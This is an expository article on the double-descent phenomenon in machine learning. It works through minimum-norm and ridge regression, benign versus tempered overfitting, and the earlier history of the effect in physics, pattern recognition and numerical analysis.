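These conditions help explain why the peak is rare in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision Transformers improve with size, and suggests early stopping and stochastic gradient descent as possible reasons. A simpler reason for language models is that they are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, and Advani and Saxe had noted that overtraining cannot occur when every example is new.

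### Which textbook claims the results contradict

The experiments that varied model size, by Advani and Saxe, Spigler, Neal, Belkin and Nakkiran, contradict the claim that test error is U-shaped in model size. They contradict it only beyond the interpolation threshold, and Belkin's and Nakkiran's curves are still U-shaped below it. Zhang's random-label test and the kernel experiments of 2018 do not bear on this claim.

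Zhang's networks trained on true labels contradict the claim that zero training error means poor prediction. The kernel machines contradict it more decisively, because they were trained on labels that were certainly noisy. Belkin's and Nakkiran's large models also contradict it. Their models at the threshold do not, because models that can only just fit the training data exactly often predict badly.

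Zhang's networks and the kernel machines predicted well where the available bounds guaranteed nothing, which contradicts the belief that such bounds explain which models will predict well. None of these experiments contradicts the narrower claim that guarantees require limited capacity, if that claim refers to Vapnik's theorems, because those theorems give only upper bounds on error.

The advice to use fewer parameters than data points fails most clearly. All of Zhang's CIFAR-10 networks had more than twenty times as many parameters as training images, and in Belkin's random-feature experiments the largest models performed best. Following the advice does avoid the peak in test error near the interpolation threshold, which is useful for anyone who has noisy labels, uses no regularisation and cannot train a model well beyond that threshold.

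## Why test error can fall again: minimum-norm regression worked through

Double descent appears even in linear regression, which is simple enough that the whole curve can be calculated. The calculation explains the peak and the second fall without using anything specific to neural networks.

### One best fit or infinitely many

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each described by $p$ numbers called features. Each outcome is a weighted sum of the features, with true weights $\beta$, plus random noise of variance $s^2$. The table $X$ has one row per example and one column per feature, and $y$ is the list of outcomes. A least-squares fit is a list of weights $b$ that minimises $\|y-Xb\|^2$, the sum of squared training errors.

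With fewer features than examples, there is normally one best $b$, and it leaves some training error. With more features than examples, infinitely many choices of $b$ fit every outcome exactly. Of these, the minimum-norm solution is the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum:

$$\hat\beta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y.$$

To fit a single example with features 1 and 2 and outcome 5, the weights must satisfy $b_1+2b_2=5$, so (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit exactly. Their sums of squares are 25, 10 and 5, and (1, 2) has the smallest sum of any exact fit.

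Gradient descent finds this solution without an explicit penalty on the size of the weights, if it starts with all weights at zero. Each step adds a multiple of $X^\top(y-Xb)$, which is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so $b$ is always such a sum. Only one exact fit has that form. Every other exact fit differs from it by a vector at right angles to all the training inputs, so it is longer by Pythagoras's theorem. In the example, gradient descent from (0, 0) moves along the direction (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2). From (4, 0) it would stop at (4.2, 0.4), because training on a single example cannot change the part of the starting point that is at right angles to it. For the same reason, large starting weights do lasting harm in overparameterised networks, as Advani and Saxe found.

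A different algorithm can find a different exact fit. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023), a set of notes on lectures by Nathan Srebro, compares gradient descent with coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time. Coordinate descent ends near the exact fit whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, which in the example is (0, 2.5). The choice of algorithm is therefore a form of regularisation, even when the programmer has added no penalty.

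### Why the error explodes when features equal examples

The smallest case has one example and one feature, and the exact fit is $b=y/x$. If $x$ is 0.1, the noise in $y$ is multiplied by 10 and its variance by 100. A second example with $x=1$ would reduce the variance multiplier to $1/(0.1^2+1^2)$, or 0.99. Giving the original example a second feature with value 1 instead, and taking the minimum-norm solution, also reduces it to 0.99. Extra data and extra features both reduce the variance because the fit no longer divides by a small number.

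For larger tables, the singular values $d_1, d_2, \dots$ of $X$ take the place of $x$. They measure how strongly the training inputs vary along a set of perpendicular directions. Least squares divides by $d_i$ along the $i$th direction, so noise adds $s^2/d_i^2$ to the squared error in the weights. If the entries of $X$ are independent random numbers with variance 1, the singular values lie roughly between $|\sqrt n-\sqrt p|$ and $\sqrt n+\sqrt p$. With 200 examples and 100 features, the smallest is about 4.1, so least squares multiplies the noise variance by at most about 0.06 in any direction. With 400 features, the smallest is about 5.9 and the largest multiplier is about 0.03. With 200 features, the smallest is typically around 0.07, which gives a multiplier of about 200 in that direction.

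### The error curve for uncorrelated features

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the resulting curve. Two of the four authors, Trevor Hastie and Ryan Tibshirani, are statisticians, and Hastie co-wrote the textbook with the much-quoted warning about zero training error. The curve shows the excess risk, which is the test error minus the noise variance that no method can avoid. Let $g=p/n$, and let $r^2$ be the signal strength, the sum of the squared true weights. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and $n$ and $p$ grow together with $g$ and $r^2$ fixed, the excess risk tends to

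$$\begin{cases} s^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & \text{if } g<1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1g\right)+s^2\,\dfrac{1}{g-1} & \text{if } g>1.\end{cases}$$

Below the threshold, the estimate has no bias and all the excess risk comes from noise. Above it, the minimum-norm solution is a combination of only $n$ inputs in a space of $p$ dimensions. On average it captures a fraction $n/p$ of the signal, and the missing remainder gives the term $r^2(1-1/g)$. The noise term falls as $g$ grows, because with more features the solution can fit the noise in the training labels using smaller weights.

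The table uses $r^2=5$ and $s^2=1$. The last column is for ridge regression, explained below, with the best possible penalty.

| Features per example, $g$ | Risk from lost signal | Risk from noise | Excess risk | Excess risk with best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
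| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.19 |
| no limit | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 5. The fitted model does worse than that between $g=0.83$ and $g=1.25$.

The formula is a limit, but it is already accurate at moderate sizes. With 200 examples and Gaussian features, the exact average is 1.01 at $g=0.5$ and 9.47 at $g=0.9$. The features also don't have to be independent. Hastie and colleagues proved that the same limits hold for certain features produced by a one-layer network with fixed random weights. They presented the uncorrelated case as a straightforward use of known random-matrix results. Physicists had published curves for the same solution in 1989 and 1990, calling it the "pseudo-inverse".

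In this example, the test error in the second descent never falls below that of the best small model. Its lowest value there is 3.47, at $g=1.81$, and any model with $g$ below about 0.78 does better. This happens because the true outcome depends on exactly the $p$ features in the model, and the total signal stays the same as $p$ changes. A small $p$ therefore makes the problem easier without leaving out anything relevant, whereas in practice a small model usually leaves out something useful.

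### When the largest models predict best

Hastie and colleagues changed the example so that the outcome also depends on features left out of the model. If the included features capture a fraction $\kappa$ of the signal, the missing part, $r^2(1-\kappa)$, adds to the error directly and also acts as extra noise during training. Adding features now reduces both the direct error and the extra noise.

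In one version the unseen fraction is $(1+g)^{-a}$. With $a=1.5$ and the same signal and noise as before, the best model below the threshold has an excess risk of 4.93, at about one feature for every ten examples. The best model above it has an excess risk of 4.33, at about 3.5 features per example, and the risk rises again at larger $g$. The best model overall is now above the threshold, but only by a small margin, and both models are only a little better than always predicting zero.

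In this version, test error can peak even when the outcomes have no noise. Setting $s^2=0$ leaves the term $r^2(1-\kappa)/(g-1)$, which still grows without limit near the threshold. This supports Nakkiran's suggestion that label noise in the network experiments stood in for a mismatch between model and data.

The case for very large models is stronger when the outcome depends on a few hidden variables and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. Each new feature then adds information about those variables, and the measurement errors average out. For natural parameter choices, Hastie and colleagues found that the excess risk fell steadily beyond the threshold and was lowest when $p$ was far larger than $n$. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) also reports curves that peak near $p=n$ and then fall towards their minimum as $p$ grows. So the second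 descent reaches a lower error than the best small model if the extra features carry enough new information about the outcome, or if the data vary most in the directions that matter for prediction.

Gerbelot and colleagues attribute the second descent to a change in what the horizontal axis measures. Below the threshold, adding features gives the model more freedom, but above it the model always fits the training data exactly, and adding features brings it closer to an ideal model of infinite size, such as the kernel machine in Belkin's random-wave experiment. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) describes the related criticism that the way researchers add parameters in the simpler experiments changes exactly at the threshold, which matters for effective parameter counts.

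### Ridge regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regression minimises $\|y-Xb\|^2+\lambda\|b\|^2$, where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. Along a direction with singular value $d$, noise adds $s^2d^2/(d^2+\lambda)^2$ to the squared error instead of the $s^2/d^2$ it adds without the penalty. This is at most $s^2/(4\lambda)$, even when $d$ is close to zero. The penalty also shrinks the signal, which introduces some bias.

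Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues showed in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) that the best penalty for uncorrelated Gaussian features is $ps^2/r^2$. With 200 examples, 200 features and the signal and noise used above, that is 40. The noise variance is then multiplied by at most about 0.006 in any direction, compared with about 200 in the worst direction without a penalty. The excess risk at $g=1$ is 1.79, whereas the unpenalised formula has no finite value there.

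They also proved that with the best penalty, an extra training example never increases the expected error in this setting, whatever the true weights, $n$ and $p$. In a related setting, where each model is fitted to random combinations of a fixed set of features, larger models are never worse. (The ridge column in the table rises with $g$ because each row is a different and harder problem.) Random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks behaved similarly in their experiments. However, they constructed an artificial dataset, noisier in some places than others, for which an extra example can increase the expected error even with the best ridge penalty.

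The best penalty depends on $r^2$ and $s^2$, which are unknown in practice. Hastie and colleagues proved that leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each example on a model fitted to all the others, finds an equally good penalty in the limit of large samples. They also note that stopping gradient descent early is closely related to ridge regression, which helps explain why early stopping usually removed the peak in the neural-network experiments.

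Tuning the penalty can even reverse the advice about model size. In the example with unseen features, the lowest excess risk with a tuned penalty is about 3.7, close to the threshold where the unpenalised model is at its worst. But with noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, the best penalty for very large models is almost zero, so exact fitting is the right choice.

### Benign overfitting is a claim about noise

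Double descent describes the shape of the test-error curve, while benign overfitting concerns the effect of fitting noise, and either can occur without the other. Some surveys and papers nonetheless treat them as the same thing. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) introduces them as two names for one curve, and *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) as two names for one observation.

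Uncorrelated features give double descent without benign overfitting. At $g=2$, noise alone adds 1 to the excess risk, which equals the noise variance. Collecting more data does not reduce this if the number of features grows in proportion. At very large $g$, noise adds almost nothing to the excess risk, but the model also loses almost all of the signal. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) likewise cautions that overfitting need not be benign for uncorrelated features when $p$ and $n$ grow in proportion.

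Conversely, the kernel machines of Belkin, Ma and Mandal overfitted almost benignly in experiments that did not vary model size, so explaining the peak would not have explained that result.

### How an exact fit can hide noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm solution overfits benignly. Their answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, largest first (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Two "effective ranks" describe the directions that remain after the top $k$:

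$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i}{\mu_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\mu_i^2}.$$

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those all have the same variance, and are smaller if a few of them dominate. (They have nothing to do with the signal strength $r^2$.) Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a constant. If $k^*$ is below a fixed fraction of $n$, and the noise is Gaussian, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the excess risk is at most

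$$c\,\|\beta\|^2\mu_1\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{r_0}{n}},\ \frac{r_0}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right\}+c\,\ln(1/\delta)\,s^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

where $c$ is another constant and $\delta$ is not extremely small. The first part is signal that the fit distorts, and the second is harm from noise. The average excess risk is also at least $\frac{s^2}{c}\left(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$, so the noise part cannot be much smaller than the upper bound suggests. If $k^*$ is above that fraction of $n$, the average excess risk is at least a fixed fraction of the noise variance, and overfitting is not benign.

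Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of problems benign if three ratios go to zero as $n$ grows:

- $r_0/n$: the total variance of the inputs, measured against the strongest direction, is small compared with the number of examples. The model can then learn the signal.
- $k^*/n$: there are far fewer strong directions than examples.
- $n/R_{k^*}$: there are far more weak directions than examples, and their variances are similar enough for the noise to spread thinly over them.

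For example, if 1,000 training examples have inputs with 10 strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.0001, then $r_0$ is 20, $k^*$ is 10 (as long as $b$ is at most 100), and $R_{10}$ is 100,000. The three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so ignoring constants, noise adds about 2% of its variance to the excess risk.

The minimum-norm solution fits the error in a training label mostly by using the weak part of that example's input, which is a nearly unique pattern across 100,000 directions. This reproduces the full error on that example. A new input has a different weak pattern, almost at right angles to the first, so typically only about 0.3% of the error carries over to its prediction. The errors carried over from all thousand examples have random signs and partly cancel, and the variance of their sum is about 1% of the noise variance. Estimating the ten strong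 weights from a thousand examples adds another 1%. The weak directions also have almost the same effect as a ridge penalty on the strong ones, so an exact fit can be regularised without an explicit penalty.

It is less clear how common such data are. If the inputs have infinitely many directions and their variances stay fixed as $n$ grows, the conditions are very restrictive. For variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, where $\beta$ is here an exponent, overfitting is benign only when $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is greater than 1. Slower decay makes the total variance infinite, and with faster decay the low-variance directions cannot absorb the noise harmlessly. The conditions are much easier to satisfy when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, and the inputs contain a little noise of equal variance in every direction.

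Bartlett and colleagues called extending their theorem to deep networks an important open problem. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models during training, but they violate the theorem's assumption that the inputs are built from independent components. Hastie and colleagues point out that the linear approximation also leaves out how networks learn their own features.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

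Later work found that standard networks do not meet the strict definition. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies methods by what happens to their test error as the number of examples grows without limit. Belkin and Nakkiran, two of the researchers best known for double descent, co-wrote the paper and so helped narrow the claims about harmless overfitting.

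| Type | Test error with unlimited data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the best possible | ridge regression with a suitable kernel; networks stopped early |
| Tempered | worse than the best possible, but finite and better than guessing | nearest neighbour; Laplacian kernel; networks trained to an exact fit |
| Catastrophic | infinite in regression, no better than guessing in classification | regression with $p=n$; Gaussian kernel without a penalty |

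The benign row includes methods that do not fit exactly, because the classification covers any learning method.

For kernel machines without a penalty, the type again depends on how quickly the variances fall. If the $i$th variance is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1, the test error tends to $\alpha s^2$. For the Laplacian kernel in $d$ dimensions, $\alpha$ is $1+1/d$, so exact fitting leaves the test error 50% above the noise variance in two dimensions but only 10% above it in ten. For the Gaussian kernel, the variances fall so fast that the error grows without limit. The derivation starts from an approximation from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it.

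This seems to conflict with the 2018 experiments, in which Gaussian and Laplacian kernels predicted about equally well on handwritten digits. The kernels probably performed alike because those inputs had hundreds of dimensions. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues, the Gaussian kernel's error began to grow at larger sample sizes when the dimension was higher, so a real dataset may be too small to show this growth. Bartlett's results are more favourable largely because they mostly let the dimension grow with the sample size, whereas Mallinar and colleagues keep it fixed, which they consider more realistic.

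For networks the evidence is experimental. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image network to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. When the network fitted every label, its test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and more data did not remove the effect. Across their classification experiments, the error on correctly labelled test data seemed to approach the share of flipped labels, so flipping 10% added about ten percentage points of error, which is harmful but far from catastrophic. When they trained a similar network to recognise digits and stopped training early, its error approached zero as the data grew, even with many wrong labels. They used only small and medium-sized datasets, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

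According to lecture notes by Gerbelot and colleagues, Srebro estimates that researchers "probably understand about 95% of double descent". Srebro finds the rise and fall of the curve unsurprising, and is much more surprised that exact fits to noisy data predict well. The linear calculations support this view of the curve, though they do not predict where the peak will fall for a given deep network. The notes describe the harmless fitting of noise, or benign overfitting, as well understood for least squares but a big unsolved challenge beyond it. Questions remained open in 2025 even for linear classifiers that choose between two labels. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* reports that theorists understood benign overfitting least well when the signal was strong, which is where one would expect it to occur most easily.

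## The same curve in earlier physics, pattern recognition and numerical analysis

Double descent requires only linear regression and the minimum-norm solution, which Roger Penrose described in general form in 1956. Anyone who used that solution with about as many features as training examples could have seen the peak in test error, and from 1989 onwards several groups did. Most of them plotted the error against the number of training examples instead of the size of the model, which hides the resemblance to the curves of 2019.

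### Sample size and model size on the horizontal axis

With signal and noise held fixed, the regression formula in the previous section depends only on the ratio of features to examples. Reading its table from the bottom up therefore gives the excess risk of a model with 200 features as its training set grows. The excess risk is 4.25 with 40 examples, 3.50 with 100, 10.45 with 182, 1.00 with 400 and 0.11 with 2,000. It peaks at 200 examples, where the formula has no finite value.

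Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* that the key to the older literature is the sample size relative to the complexity of the model. Shi, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks*, add that plotting sample size is practical because a real dataset has a fixed number of features, but a researcher can hold back some of the labels. By holding back labels, they found double descent in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations.

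The two kinds of curve still show different things. On a model-size axis, the overparameterised models lie to the right of the peak, and one can compare them with the best small model trained on the same data. On a sample-size axis, the overparameterised cases lie to the left, where data are scarce, and the final descent on the right is the ordinary benefit of more data. A sample-size curve can show the peak and the harm that extra examples sometimes do, but it cannot show a very large model beating the best small one.

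### Physicists and the perceptron, 1989 to 1997

In the 1980s physicists began to apply statistical mechanics, the theory of systems with very many interacting parts, to neural networks. They often studied the perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, which learned from examples labelled by a "teacher" network. They let the number of weights and the number of examples grow together at a fixed ratio, and usually plotted results against the number of examples per weight, $\alpha$, which is $1/g$ in the notation of the previous section. For a linear perceptron the interpolation threshold is at $\alpha=1$.

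The earliest record that Loog and colleagues list is a 1989 article in *Europhysics Letters* by three researchers at the French electronics company Thomson-CSF. They used minimum-norm regression, which they called the pseudo-inverse solution, to sort artificial data into two classes, and their experiments showed double descent as the number of examples grew. *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (Vallet, Cailton and Refregier, 1989), by the same three researchers, treated the effect as a fault to repair. The classifier could do very well on training examples and rather badly on new ones. They linked this to the spread of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is closely related to the explanation by small singular values, and proposed two remedies, one linear and one using a two-layer network.

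In 1990, Manfred Opper, Wolfgang Kinzel and two colleagues proved that, in particular settings with very many inputs, the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as $\alpha$ moves away from 1 in either direction. They also analysed the perceptron with the widest possible margin, whose error does not peak there.

In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, Krogh and Hertz tracked the error over time as a linear perceptron learned from random inputs of plus and minus one. Without noise, and with all weights initially zero, they found no peak in the final error. On a scale where an untrained network has an error of 1, the final error is $1-\alpha$ up to the threshold and zero beyond it, because the weights are determined exactly once there are as many independent examples as weights. But training slows near the threshold, where the time needed grows in proportion to $1/(\sqrt\alpha-1)^2$.

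Krogh and Hertz found that noise changes this result. Above the threshold, adding random disturbances of strength $T$ to the weights during training adds an error that grows without limit as $\alpha$ falls to 1. Their integral for this added error evaluates to $T/(\alpha-1)$, the same form as the noise term in the regression formula. Below the threshold, the disturbances accumulate in directions that no example constrains, so the error grows for as long as training continues.

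Krogh and Hertz also found, as a side result, that if the starting weights are random, with variance $w^2$ relative to the teacher's weights, the final error below the threshold is $(1+w^2)(1-\alpha)$. Advani and Saxe described the same lasting harm from large starting weights in 2017. Krogh and Hertz noted that weight decay removes the excess error, but they made no claim about larger networks and called their model "much simpler than most real-life training problems".

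In 1991, Yann LeCun, Ido Kanter and Sara Solla calculated the eigenvalues of the same kind of matrix to work out how long a simple network takes to learn. Their article therefore belongs more to the history of the mechanism than to that of the test-error curve. By 1993 the curve had appeared in a review of the field by Timothy Watkin, Albrecht Rau and Michael Biehl in *Reviews of Modern Physics*, where Shi and colleagues point to a plot of the pseudo-inverse's performance.

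Bös and Opper (1997), in *Dynamics of Training*, came closest to the formula of 2019. Their student is a linear perceptron with random inputs, and its teacher can have a non-linear output that no linear student can reproduce. Let $H^2$ be the part of the teacher's output variance that a linear student can capture, and $G$ the whole. When training runs for an unlimited time, the time-dependent terms in their equations vanish and the test error, which they define as half the mean squared difference, becomes

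$$\begin{cases}\dfrac{G-H^2}{2}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\alpha}+\dfrac{H^2}{2}(1-\alpha) & \text{if } \alpha<1,\\[2ex] \dfrac{G-H^2}{2}\cdot\dfrac{\alpha}{\alpha-1} & \text{if } \alpha>1.\end{cases}$$

This is the curve that Hastie and colleagues calculated for uncorrelated features, with $H^2$ as the signal and $G-H^2$ as the noise, apart from the factor of one half and the error that no linear student can avoid. These labels have no added noise, but the mismatch between a linear student and a non-linear teacher is enough to produce the peak, as in the later regression example with unseen features.

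Bös and Opper ran simulations with 200 weights and a teacher whose output was $\tanh(5h)$, where $h$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. For that case $G$ is about 0.84 and $H^2$ about 0.62, and the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | Final test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 |
| 80 | 0.37 |
| 160 | 0.63 |
| 180 | 1.16 |
| 220 | 1.25 |
| 300 | 0.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.13 |

The error triples when the number of examples rises from 80 to 180. Bös and Opper described such cases as overfitting near $\alpha=1$, but they were mainly interested in how long to train. Training to the end takes longer and longer near the threshold, whereas training only until the test error starts to rise takes slightly longer there than elsewhere. They hoped to extend the method to "other, more realistic models".

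### Pattern recognition and two kinds of peaking

Researchers in pattern recognition, the engineering field that builds classifiers for images and signals, used the word "peaking" in two senses. In the older sense, accuracy peaks. A classifier improves as it receives more features, then gets worse because the later features add more noise than information. The accuracy curve is the U-shaped error curve turned upside down. Duin (1978), a doctoral thesis from the Netherlands, has a section on "the peaking phenomenon" and another on the results of Hughes, who had studied how classifier accuracy changes as the number of measurements grows. In the newer sense, test error peaks where the number of features equals the number of examples.

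A teaching example on the pattern-recognition website 37steps, the *trunks example*, describes two different effects. The error of one classifier has a "very remarkable peak" at exactly 50 features, the number of training objects. A few lines later, "the peaking phenomenon" means that every classifier eventually suffers from features that are almost pure noise. An old publication that mentions peaking is therefore not necessarily an early report of double descent.

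The classifier with the remarkable peak is the Fisher linear discriminant. It separates two classes with a flat boundary, which it calculates from the class averages and the inverse of the covariance matrix. When there are fewer examples than features, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the "pseudo-Fisher" version uses the pseudo-inverse, which makes it equivalent to minimum-norm regression. Šarūnas Raudys and Robert Duin analysed its expected error mathematically in 1998, and Loog and colleagues call this the original analysis of double descent for this classifier.

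Skurichina and Duin's *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features* (1999) describes the whole curve in words, as does the conference version, *Regularization by Adding Redundant Features* (1998). As the training set grows, the error falls to a minimum, rises to a maximum where the number of examples equals the number of features, and then falls again. Their remedy was to add useless features, and the regression formula is consistent with this. With 200 examples and 200 features, the excess risk has no finite value. Adding 200 features unrelated to the outcome lowers it to 3.50, for the signal and noise used earlier, because the model is then well past the threshold.

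Skurichina and Duin had in effect observed the second descent as model size increased. They interpreted their result as noise injection, a form of regularisation for training sets of a critical size, and did not present it as a reason to prefer large models.

Within two years researchers could mention the peak in passing. *Combining fisher linear discriminants for dissimilarity representations* (2000) describes each object by how much it differs from each training object. There is therefore one feature per training example, which puts the pseudo-Fisher classifier exactly at the threshold. The abstract calls this "the most inconvenient" situation for the method, cites an earlier source for the peak, and proposes combining several classifiers to avoid it.

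Duin's 2000 conference paper, *Classifiers in almost empty spaces*, contains the earlier curves most like those of 2019. According to Loog and colleagues, it was the first to plot error against the number of features on real-world data, and two of its plots look quite similar to the random-feature curves of Belkin and colleagues. It also drew a more general lesson than the other earlier work, arguing that new techniques made it possible to build reliable classifiers from very small samples, for instance in image recognition with every pixel as a feature. But Duin credited support vector machines and subspace classifiers with getting round the difficulty of high dimensions, so he was arguing for particular methods, not for exact fitting in general.

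The lesson did not quickly change what students learned. *Curse of dimensionality*, from 37steps, describes teaching hundreds of students over 25 years to avoid spaces with many dimensions relative to the sample size. Although the field had documented the peak, it also taught a long-standing rule of thumb that the second descent calls into question, that the number of features should be at most half the number of examples. The rule came from a result by Thomas Cover: with twice as many examples as dimensions, a flat boundary can separate half of all possible labellings, and with fewer examples than dimensions it can separate all of them. After telling this story, *Curse of dimensionality* says "there is something wrong" with it.

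By 2009 the peak was familiar enough to help explain a software fault. In *On the Peaking Phenomenon of the Lasso in Model Selection*, Krämer (2009) tested the lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. In simulations with 90 features, of which 20 mattered, the test error fell as the training set grew from 10 examples to 200, except for a sharp peak at 90. The penalty should have prevented this peak, but a standard program expressed the penalty as a fraction of the size of the unpenalised least-squares weights. Those weights become huge when the number of examples equals the number of features, so a fraction chosen on slightly smaller samples was badly wrong for the full sample. Rescaling the fraction solved the problem.

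Krämer called the peak "well-documented" and cited Opper, Raudys and Duin, and a study of gene networks, so one reference list already included work from both physics and pattern recognition. Yet in the same note Krämer called the results "unexpected" and described a steadily falling error curve as common sense. A machine-learning researcher could still first encounter the peak by accident.

### Runge's oscillations and the pseudo-inverse

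Numerical analysts, who study how to compute with functions and matrices, knew the two sides of the curve separately. Trefethen (2026) shows both in one example in his one-page note *Double Descent*. The example resembles the earlier sine-wave table but continues past the threshold, where that table stopped. He samples the function $\tanh(10x)$ at 51 equally spaced points between $-1$ and $1$ and fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100 by least squares. He measures the error as the largest gap between the polynomial and the function anywhere in the interval.

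A higher degree helps at first, but then the polynomials start to swing wildly between the sample points near the two ends, an effect Carl Runge described in 1901. At degree 50 the polynomial has 51 coefficients and passes through every point, and its largest error exceeds ten million. This error comes from forcing a polynomial through equally spaced points. The data contain no noise, and Trefethen stresses that rounding errors play no part either.

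Beyond degree 50, infinitely many polynomials fit the points. Trefethen dates this half of the curve to the 1970s, when methods based on the singular value decomposition gave programmers a standard way to choose among the solutions. These methods set negligible singular values to zero and compute a pseudo-inverse. With this choice the error drops steeply between degrees 50 and 58, and the huge oscillations disappear.

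The polynomials in the second descent still do not fit the function very closely, and their error does not go to zero as the degree rises. The fit improves if the method penalises higher degrees more heavily. Trefethen adds that methods designed for such a simple problem do better. The example illustrates the shape of the curve but gives no reason to prefer very large models.

He asks whether anyone put the two halves of the curve together before 2019. The question may still be open for polynomials through equally spaced points. For minimum-norm regression, the answer is yes. By 1990 the physicists had a single formula covering both sides of the peak, and by 2000 Duin had plotted both sides against the number of features.

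### The exchange in *PNAS*

In their 2019 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), Belkin and colleagues included a passage headed "Historical Absence". They suggested that double descent "may have been historically overlooked on account of several cultural and practical barriers", and offered reasons for each kind of model:

- Classical work on linear models usually assumed a small, fixed set of features, so nobody increased the model's size past the threshold.
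- Statisticians who used richer models almost always regularised them, which can flatten the peak or prevent an exact fit altogether.
- Researchers had introduced random Fourier features as a cheap substitute for kernel machines. The saving exists only when there are far fewer features than examples, so they had little reason to try more.
- Small neural networks often train badly, the peak is narrow enough to miss, and programmers usually stop training early.

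This is a plausible explanation of why most statisticians and programmers never saw the peak. The reasons about regularisation and early stopping also fit the older records, in which the peak appears without such precautions. But the first reason does not apply to the physicists or the Dutch pattern-recognition researchers, who used linear models and deliberately varied the ratio of examples to features.

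Belkin and colleagues called the pattern "previously unknown" in their first-page summary, but their article cited earlier observations of the transition in neural networks by Bös and Opper, and more recent ones by Advani and Saxe, by Neal and by Spigler. The two statements are consistent if "pattern" means the whole curve across many kinds of model, but a reader who saw only the summary would not have guessed that part of it had been observed more than twenty years earlier.

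Loog and colleagues objected in a letter that the journal published in May 2020. They wrote that the twofold descent may come as a surprise, but "it has not been overlooked historically", and cited the work from Vallet to Duin as evidence. They had a stake in the claim, since all five worked at Delft University of Technology, where Duin had done his work, and two of their citations were to their own papers. But the older papers do support their main point. Skurichina and Duin's abstract describes the whole shape of the curve, and Bös and Opper's equations, which the letter does not mention, contain it too.

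The letter also gave reasons to think that the peak does not always appear and that a curve can have more than one. Support vector machines had shown no peak in the Delft experiments. A 2016 study by two of the letter's authors found that adding unlabelled data to the pseudo-Fisher classifier could flatten the peak or make it worse. Other work from the group had found learning curves with several descents, even for models with fewer parameters than examples.

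Loog et al. wrote that the 2019 findings "go, significantly, beyond" those for minimum-norm regression, and gave two-layer neural networks and random forests as examples. The same issue carried a one-page reply, *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL* (2020), whose title, "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon", uses the pattern-recognition name for the effect.

### How far the older and newer results overlap

The overlap is greatest in the 2019 experiment with random Fourier features, which used minimum-norm linear regression, as Vallet and Duin had done. To diagnose the peak in test error, Belkin and colleagues plotted the size of the fitted coefficients and found that it also peaks at the threshold. Krämer had plotted the size of the least-squares weights ten years earlier, with the same result. Belkin and colleagues added an argument from smoothness, which gives a reason to expect the test error to keep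 falling past the threshold.

These older records contain nothing comparable to the experiments on random forests, boosting, and neural networks whose weights all change during training. Vallet had proposed a two-layer network as a cure for overfitting, but Belkin and colleagues found the peak in such networks too. Spigler had found it in deeper networks shortly before, and Nakkiran found it in them later. The linear theory of the 1990s made these results less surprising but did not predict them, because it assumed fixed inputs and a closed-form solution.

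The two literatures also differ on where the error is lowest. In the physicists' models, the student and the teacher had the same number of weights, and the best results came from having many more examples than weights. In the table for Bös and Opper's simulations, the lowest error on the overparameterised side is about 0.37, against 0.13 with 2,000 examples. These models gave no grounds for choosing a larger network, because extra weights would not have helped the student match the teacher. Belkin and colleagues kept the data fixed and enlarged the model, and on most of their datasets the error fell lower in the second descent than at the bottom of the first U.

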